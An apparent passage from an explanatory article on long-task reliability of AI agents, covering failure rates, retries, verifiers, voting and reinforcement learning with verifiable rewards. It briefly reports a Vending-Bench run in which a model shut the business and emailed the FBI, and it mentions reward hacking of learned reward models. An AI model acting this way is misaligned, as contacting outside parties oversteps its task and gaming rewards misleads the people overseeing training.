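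In this example, the overall hazard rate falls from 25.5% in the first hour to 17%, 11% and 7% in the next three, even though the agent learns nothing and the risk on each task stays constant. The rate falls because attempts at hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy ones. Ord pointed out this effect in a 2025 footnote. It means a constant hazard rate could still be right for every individual task.

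There is good evidence that tasks differ this much. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks. The 50% chance of success therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task the agent has been given.

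Noise in the human times probably lowers *k* as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one-third and three times the task's true length. Errors this large make some long tasks look short and vice versa, so success seems to depend less on length than it does. Given this noise and the mixing of people in the human curve, *k* alone provides little reason to conclude that people recover from errors better than agents do.

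### Breakdowns

A smooth curve also doesn't show how individual attempts fail. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business by emailing suppliers, restocking, setting prices and collecting cash. Each part of the job is simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in at least one of those runs, the model sold nothing.

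The failures usually began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of an order's expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped calling its tools properly and, for some 1,300 messages, only wrote that it was about to use them.

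Lack of memory does not seem to explain this. The day a model stopped selling barely correlated with the day its memory filled up, and in a test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

These runs don't follow *p*ⁿ. The first error was small and easy to fix, and nearly all the damage came from how the agent responded to it. The same thing happens when a racing car drifts off the road or a model copies its own wrong totals. Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

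Later models could complete long tasks without breakdowns of this kind. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the sequel, which covers a full simulated year and adds delays and dishonest or difficult suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on it in February 2026, averaging $8,017. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs, which created both tests, as saying that the best models "don't struggle" with staying coherent any more. Opus 4.6 stood out for its skill at business, such as negotiating and choosing prices.

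### Doing it again

Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether it will succeed tomorrow at what it did today. τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. After *n* runs with *c* successes, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes:

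pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass^8 is only 2.2%, while its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 100%. The first number is harsher than it should be for this agent. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time, and the estimate is dependable only as an average over many tasks.

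Pass^k can distinguish agents with the same average score. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass^8 of 50%. The second agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise separates tasks that an agent solves every time from those it solves sometimes or never.

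Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on the general-assistant questions of GAIA, running each task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the agent's success rate on it. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

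Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved much less over those two years than accuracy did. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended ones leave more ways to fail. That would fit the case for scoped agents, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it. The researchers also dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

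Models can be inconsistent even on tasks with only one step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

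These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the test consists of questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The models also had no tools or feedback to help them catch mistakes. Still, the results make the occasional failures on METR's shortest tasks less surprising.

### What *p*ⁿ is good for

The formula works well for tasks not much longer than the ones tested. If an agent succeeds at 90% of 30-minute tasks, a constant hazard rate predicts 81% for one-hour tasks and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 predicts 85%, a small difference in practice. For eight-hour tasks, they predict 19% and 57%. That gap is too wide to estimate the agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks without testing it on tasks of that length.

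The formula *p*ⁿ also applies to a large batch of separate jobs that must all be correct, provided that errors are independent. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could split them up and do them in parallel. But if a customer needs all 1,000 answers to be right, the chance of success is still *p*ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance of solving one problem and *n* is the number of problems.

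For a single long task, *p*ⁿ is better as a warning than as a forecast. It gives the accuracy an agent would need if nothing caught its mistakes, which is useful to know before removing the checks. No better general formula is available yet. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and still list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

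## What changes when attempts can be checked and repeated?

The formula *p*ⁿ applies when an agent gets one try at each step, but many agents can try again. An agent repairing the login page can run the tests, throw away a bad edit and write another. How much this helps depends on how soon the agent finds out that the edit was bad.

### Where the check goes

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task 7.7% of the time if nothing checks its work.

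Now add a perfect check at the very end, and let the agent start again from the beginning whenever the result fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the average number of attempts needed, *E*, satisfies

*E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*

because the agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *q* it is then back where it started. Solving for *E* gives 1/*q*. With *q* at 7.7%, that is 13 attempts of 50 steps each, or 650 steps. For any task, the average is *n*/*p*ⁿ steps.

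If the perfect check comes after every step, the agent only has to repeat the step it got wrong. By the same reasoning, each step takes 1/*p* tries on average, so the whole task takes *n*/*p* steps, or about 53. A check after every *m* steps falls in between, at *n*/*p*ᵐ. The table gives the average number of steps for an agent with 95% accuracy:

| Length of task | Check only at the end | Check every five steps | Check after each step |
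|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 650 | 65 | 53 |
| 100 steps | 16,900 | 129 | 105 |
| 200 steps | 5.7 million | 258 | 211 |

An agent that checks only its final result and retries after each failure will eventually succeed, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the task. With regular checks along the way, the work grows only in proportion to length. Checking every three to five steps, as Kanwat advises, gives nearly all the benefit of checking every step.

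Regular checks also make the amount of work more predictable. An agent checked only at the end needs 38 attempts, or 1,900 steps, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. With a check after each step, 99% of runs take 57 steps or fewer. Chen and colleagues found that, in both training and evaluation, a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A fail after 50 steps doesn't show which step went wrong.

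### What a retry requires

This arithmetic assumes that checking takes no resources, that a second try at a step is as likely to succeed as the first, and that a failed try has no lasting effects. Programming usually meets the last condition, because a repository keeps earlier versions of every file. So does writing a proof, where someone who makes a mistake can go back a few lines. Other work often doesn't. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that sends a mistaken email or deletes an essential file.

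Suppose a perfect check follows each step, but the agent can't undo a share *u* of its errors. Each step then ends either correctly or with a permanent error, and the chance it ends correctly is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*). If one error in ten is permanent, the agent completes the 50-step task only 77% of the time. The check detects permanent errors only after the damage is done, so it's better to check such steps before they take effect, for example by having the agent write a draft that someone approves. HumanLayer's release bot works this way.

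Agents often succeed despite making mistakes, so they need fewer retries than predicted by a formula that requires every step to be right. Fan and colleagues had people with computer science degrees label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Even in successful runs, between 4% and 14% of the steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark. There were probably fewer separate mistakes than wrong steps, because a step that depended on an earlier error also counted as wrong until the agent corrected that error.

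### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks are seldom perfect. Let *f* again be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. On each try at a step, the agent does it right and the check accepts it with probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the agent does it wrong and the check accepts it anyway with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. In all other cases, the agent tries again. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

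*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Raising this to the 50th power gives the chance of completing the example task without an error:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Success on the task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 53 |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 105 |
| 10% | 0 | 77% | 52 |
| 10% | 50% | 59% | 104 |
| 80% | 0 | 13% | 51 |
| 100% (no check) | 0 | 7.7% | 50 |

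A check that misses one error in ten raises the success rate tenfold, but one that misses eight in ten is hardly worth having. The 77% figure matches the one for permanent errors because the two formulas are the same when *r* is zero. An error that the agent can't undo does as much harm as one that the check misses.

False rejections waste work, and if the check sometimes accepts wrong steps, they also lower accuracy, because each extra try gives a wrong step another chance to get through. But false acceptances are the bigger worry for an agent that can retry with little effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, makes this point after an audit of its own checks found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work.

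Language models seem poorly suited to checking the steps of an agent that uses tools. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on steps labelled by human experts and found a marked bias towards calling steps correct. The models also had trouble distinguishing errors from harmless exploration. This is partly because the task is hard. Even the experts, working independently, agreed on only 89% of the steps.

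### Many attempts, one answer

When nobody can check single steps, an agent can still make many complete attempts and submit the best one. For independent attempts at one task, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 7.7%, 13 attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. To estimate pass@k from *n* recorded attempts with *c* successes, researchers subtract from one the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only failures:

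pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Putting a model's average success rate into the first formula gives too high a figure, because some tasks are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a mathematics set called MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

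AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, was an early success with this method. It generated huge numbers of programs for each problem but could submit only ten. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed. On others, thousands remained, so a second model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Competition systems still work similarly. The one in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also narrows its programs to ten, but it groups them by the similarity of their code.

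In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone could improve a model's results. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model even then, up to 250 times on each bug report in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark from the same family as SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 15.9% of the reports with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

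However, the tests that identified the successful repairs were the benchmark's own tests, which define success. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, so 56% is the upper limit for any method of choosing among these attempts. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests also sometimes gave different results for the same repair.

Without such tests, it can be much harder to pick out a right answer. On MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing one answer per problem by taking the most common, the one a separate scoring model scored highest, or a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. Choosing the most common answer will hardly ever work when the right one appears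 in only 1% of attempts.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of a model's correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, including on problems it rarely solved. This suggests that the model wasn't simply guessing most of these answers, even with 10,000 tries at each problem. They also found one problem with a mistake in its answer key, and it was the only one for which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts.

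Repetition doesn't help when a model has no chance of success. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Switching to another model is of limited help because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar reports that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 systems in one public collection of results.

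Methods for choosing among a coding agent's attempts have improved since 2024. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent solved 55.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when a second model chose among eight. The second model predicted the test report for each repair and judged the repair by that prediction, without running any tests. Two earlier selection models reached 59.4% and 59.6% when choosing among eight attempts.

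Choosing among attempts can still go wrong. *EGSS* (2026) points out that several attempts can agree on the same plausible but wrong repair, so a vote would select it. *SWE-Replay* (2026) avoids relying on models to score attempts because models are overconfident in their scores.

### Why more attempts stop helping

An imperfect check limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose the owner of our 50-step agent accepts the first complete attempt that passes a final check, which never rejects good work but accepts 10% of bad work. Each attempt has a 7.7% chance of being right and a 9.2% chance of being wrong but accepted, so only 45% of accepted results are right.

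Iyengar gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

In the example, when the check comes only at the end of the task, the success rate is 7.7% after one attempt, 27% after five, 38% after ten and 44% after twenty. It never exceeds about 45%, because there are 12 wrong attempts for every right one and the check accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Checking after every step, with the same false acceptance rate, gave 77% success because there was only one wrong try for every 19 right ones.

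Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. For several weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

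Stroebl and colleagues then counted each right program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. If the loss is large enough, it's best not to try at all. The models usually solve easy exercises within a few attempts. After that, mostly hard exercises remain, and a program that passes the check on one of these is more likely to be wrong.

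The exercises were short and the models are now old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current agents. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong work. A proof checker avoids this ceiling because it never accepts a wrong proof, at least as long as the formal statement captures the intended claim.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests can miss a larger share of them. Iyengar finds that HumanEval's tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A better model's accepted programs can still be more reliable overall. If a weak model with the first rate is right 10% of the time and a strong one with the second rate is right 90% of the time, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared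 with 3% of the strong model's.

More checking doesn't always help. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among 64 programs, but the tests and the programs rested on the same false premise. The tests sometimes selected a wrong program when a correct one was available. Using as many as 30 tests instead of five changed how often this happened by less than half a percentage point on one set of exercises and by at most about three points on another.

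Model judges have a similar problem. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, therefore didn't help on those problems. It did help on a set of difficult science questions, where the judges were less likely to make the same mistake.

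Throwing out suspect work can backfire if the agent can't try again. In one experiment, a coding agent made a single attempt at each task, and filtering its repairs with a model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because the judge rejected some good repairs. A lenient judge worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. Iyengar recommends measuring the agent and the check on a small set of tasks with known results before deciding how many attempts to make.

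### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when there is no check at all but the task divides into very small steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to solve the whole puzzle themselves did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely.

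The researchers made each move a separate task. Every call to the model contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, which both went into the next call. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning before it answers.

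For each move, the software collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model would have practically no chance of solving the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise its chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as the researchers did, would raise it to 99.9%. On the 50-step task with 95% accuracy per step, a lead of three would give 99.3% success and take about 167 calls. A perfect check after each step would take about a third as many calls, but voting needs no check.

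Longer tasks require a larger lead, but it grows very slowly. At 99.9% accuracy, one extra vote is enough for a task about 1,000 times as long. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to *n* ln(*n*), only slightly faster than the length of the task. This holds only if each call covers few moves. If each call covers *m* moves, the answers have to agree on all of them, so the number of calls grows exponentially with *m*, as it does when results are checked only every *m* steps.

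The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the experiment, answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the model misread the position, it often repeated itself while trying to make sense of it. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because they tended to cluster on the same moves. Without the rule, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance.

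The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move took 18 votes to settle, because the model often confused the top and bottom of a stack. The two competing wrong answers gave the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the software counted their votes separately.

Voting shows which answer a model gives most often, which is useful only if that answer is right. Unlike voting, the format rule included a small outside check, because it rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 disks exactly once. But nothing checked whether a move was legal, although a few lines of code could have done so.

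The researchers also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, their system divided up multiplication problems by itself. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. This is encouraging, but multiplication divides naturally into small steps with one right answer each, and nobody knows how to divide a task like "improve our marketing" that way.

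### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting favors the most common answer, whether or not it's right. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead cuts its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead cuts it to less than 2%.

The few hard moves that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping are like this, and one of them is enough to ruin a run. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, so voting could correct it. The table shows how often it solved Checkers Jumping when each move was a separate call, with and without Meyerson and colleagues' voting rule, and with Pushkin and Abbé's overlapping forecasts:

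| Pieces a side | Single moves | Single moves with voting | Overlapping forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, which may be why the last column doesn't fall steadily. With 13 pieces a side, the forecasts used about seven million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

Pushkin and Abbé blame the extreme division into steps, which keeps the model from noticing earlier mistakes. A little history can even help. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a forecast right, it usually got the next moves right too, the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed.

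But the lack of a check seems at least as important. On its hardest moves, o4-mini usually chose the right move but left one checker out of a long row when it wrote down the new position, which made the board one square too short. A program that counts squares would catch that mistake every time. With a perfect check, a move that the model gets right three times in ten would take 3.3 tries on average, whereas voting would almost always get it wrong. Pushkin and Abbé didn't allow outside tools because they wanted to study the model on its own. An engineer can use them, and should look for a simple check before paying for more votes.

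### Can a model check its own work?

Asking a model to review its own answer is the most convenient check, but in an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), this did not improve models' reasoning without outside feedback. Outside feedback did help, and the paper cites other work in which models repaired code after seeing the results of running it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests this is because models were bad at finding mistakes but could fix them once told where they were. A failing test often provides that kind of information.

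More recent models give a more mixed picture. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to answer questions and then review their answers, with no tools or hints. In one type of problem, SAT, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult set of reasoning problems:

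| Model | SAT, before and after review | BBEH multiple choice, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 28% → 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 35% → 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 39% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 42% → 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% → 100% | 84% → 85% |

On SAT, every model improved, and the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. The models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Since 35% of its answers had been right at first, it lost more than a third of its right answers.

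In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The game has no definite right answer, so the model had no clear reason to stop revising.

Models gained more from reviewing answers on the kinds of BBEH question where answers were easier to verify. The correlation was 0.65, but it relies on other language models' ratings of how verifiable each kind of question was. The study didn't cover programming or long pieces of writing, so it can't show how well an agent would review a marketing plan or a repair to the login page.

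The comparison also favours reviewing, because a model that reviews its answer uses more computation than one that answers once. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* had already recommended comparing self-correction with methods that use several independent answers. Such methods would be hard to beat on SAT, since a short program can check every answer exactly and select a correct one if there is one.

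## Why is reinforcement learning easier where success can be checked?

Retrying a task doesn't change the model, so an agent that needs 13 attempts today will need about 13 tomorrow. Reinforcement learning uses the same test results to change the model, making the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. When a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Lambert and colleagues in 2024.

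### One round of training

Suppose a developer trains a model on the login bug. The training software makes eight copies of the repository as it was before the repair, and the model works on each copy separately. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The software then runs the tests on each copy and gives the attempt a score, or reward, of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.

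Next, it compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt's advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is its own score and the mean and standard deviation are those of all eight scores. If two attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven pass, each success has only +0.38 and the one failure has −2.65. The rarer result gets the larger push.

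Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters. Every token the model wrote in a successful attempt becomes a little more probable in its context, and every token it wrote in a failed attempt a little less. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to maximise the average over all these tokens of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so pushing a token's probability further in one round gains nothing. This keeps a single lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The original version also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, but many implementations now omit it, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). The next round starts with the updated model.

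This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

### From mathematics to agents

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. PPO, the standard method before it, needs a second model of similar size to predict partway through an answer how well it will turn out. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a lot of memory and computation. With 64 answers per question, it raised a small model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The scores still came from a reward model, a network trained to predict whether an answer was right.

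*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) used rules instead of a learned reward model to score reasoning tasks. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or compiled each programming solution and ran tests on it. The model earned a second reward, weighted equally, for using the right format. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs (reward hacking).

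DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate selected example answers. Each round of training used 32 questions, and the model produced 16 answers to each. After 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million answers, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

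DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at repairing software than the company's previous model. Testing a repair to a real project takes a long time, so the researchers had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. A program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second, but a coding agent's attempt needs a working copy of a whole project, which the training software has to set up beforehand and reset afterward. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this work as overhead that many other kinds of reinforcement learning don't have.

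Since then, developers have extended the method from single answers to whole runs of an agent. In *L0*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions by writing and running code. They treated each turn, including its reasoning and code, as one action. A small Qwen model's share of exactly correct answers rose from 22% to 41% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Newer systems allow much longer attempts, with one from early 2026 allowing up to 200 turns. They often generate attempts and update the model asynchronously, so fast attempts needn't wait for slow ones.

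### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With *G* attempts that each succeed with probability *q*, the chance that the scores differ is

1 − *q*ᴳ − (1 − *q*)ᴳ

The table gives this chance for groups of eight when nothing catches the agent's mistakes along the way, so that *q* equals *p*ⁿ:

| Length of task | 95% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step |
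|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87% | 33% |
| 20 steps | 97% | 80% |
| 50 steps | 47% | 98% |
| 100 steps | 4.6% | 97% |
| 200 steps | 0.03% | 68% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can learn from nearly every group of eight attempts at a 20-step task. On a 200-step task, it would need about 3,600 such groups, on average, to get one success. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the share of useful groups to 32% on 100-step tasks, but only to 0.2% on 200-step tasks.

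Tasks can also be too easy. An agent with 99% accuracy gets all eight attempts right on most five-step tasks, so it has little to learn from them. A suitable average success rate isn't enough either, because it may combine tasks the model always solves with tasks it never solves. For this reason, most of METR's tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon would make poor training material for it, even though their average difficulty looks ideal.

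Developers therefore try to select tasks that the model sometimes solves. Zhang and colleagues discard some of the attempts that earned either nothing or the maximum. When they trained an agent on hard questions without any such remedy, training became unstable and the model eventually collapsed, while on easy questions it learned steadily. (They used a relative of GRPO that compares attempts across a whole batch of questions, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply exactly.)

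A curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves to harder ones as the agent improves. If practice on 20-step tasks raises accuracy per step from 95% to 99%, the agent can start to learn from 200-step tasks that it would almost never have completed before.

This requires checkable tasks at every level. It also leaves out, at least for a while, the tasks that the model never solves, which are often the ones its developers most want it to learn. Practice on short tasks also may not prepare the model for long ones. If Hilton is right that long tasks are hard because they tend to contain one very hard part, practice on tasks without that part may not help much.

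### Which steps earned the reward?

Even when some attempts succeed, a single score at the end doesn't show which steps led to the success. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent opens three irrelevant files before it repairs the login page, training makes all four actions more likely.

Failures are more misleading. In the 50-step example with 95% accuracy, nearly 95% of the steps in failed attempts are correct, assuming the agent stays as accurate after a mistake, and training makes all of them less likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because right steps also appear in successful attempts and wrong ones never do. But getting one step right raises the chance of success only from zero to 8% on this task, and to 0.004% on a 200-step task. Because each step affects the final score so little, the model needs a huge number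 of attempts to learn which steps matter.

This is the credit assignment problem, and the obvious remedy is to score individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a model that judged each step of a solution. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. On two sets of mathematics problems, this worked better than a single score at the end. But *DeepSeekMath* mentions that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, are wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* used no learned step scores for reasoning, for the same reason that it avoided learned scores for final answers.

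Software agents can get some step-level feedback from programs. Zhang and colleagues reward an agent when its code runs without an error, though code that runs may still do nothing useful. *SWE-MILE* (2026) assigns credit for milestones in a software task, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a reward model that scores the process against a rubric. Both methods must define progress, which is harder than checking whether the tests pass. For example, an agent that spends ten steps reading code may be lost or may be about to find the bug.

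In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues also warn about using step-level scores both to train agents and to evaluate them, as researchers increasingly do. If both sets of scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can appear to improve without getting better at the task.

### Why code suits this training

Software meets Karpathy's conditions for practice unusually well. A developer can copy a repository a thousand times, let an agent break every copy, and start again from the original. Many projects already have tests. Public sites such as GitHub hold millions of projects, along with past repairs recorded as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. A good pull request links to a description of the problem and contains a solution and tests for it.

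According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), an environment for a long-running agent must supply a task, a state that the agent can act on, rules for how its actions change that state, feedback, and a way to determine success. To build one for a task like "improve our marketing", a developer would have to simulate the customers, and the agent would then learn to please the simulated customers rather than real ones.

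Before such environments were plentiful, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (*SWE-RL*, 2025) trained a model on pull requests without running any code. They collected about 24 million pull requests from GitHub, filtered them to 11 million, and selected bug reports from those. The model read a report and the relevant files, then wrote a repair. Its reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the text of the repair matched the one the project had accepted, or −1 if the format was wrong.

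Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified after 1,600 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round. This was the best result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. The system wrote 500 repairs for each benchmark problem and chose one using its own tests, so the 41.0% is not a success rate for single attempts.

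Text similarity is a crude check. A correct repair scores badly if it takes a different approach from the accepted one, while a faulty repair that differs from the accepted one by a single character may score almost 1 even if it lets everybody log in. The model improved anyway, which suggests that a reward can be quite inaccurate and still useful, provided better repairs score higher on average.

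### Building environments by the hundred thousand

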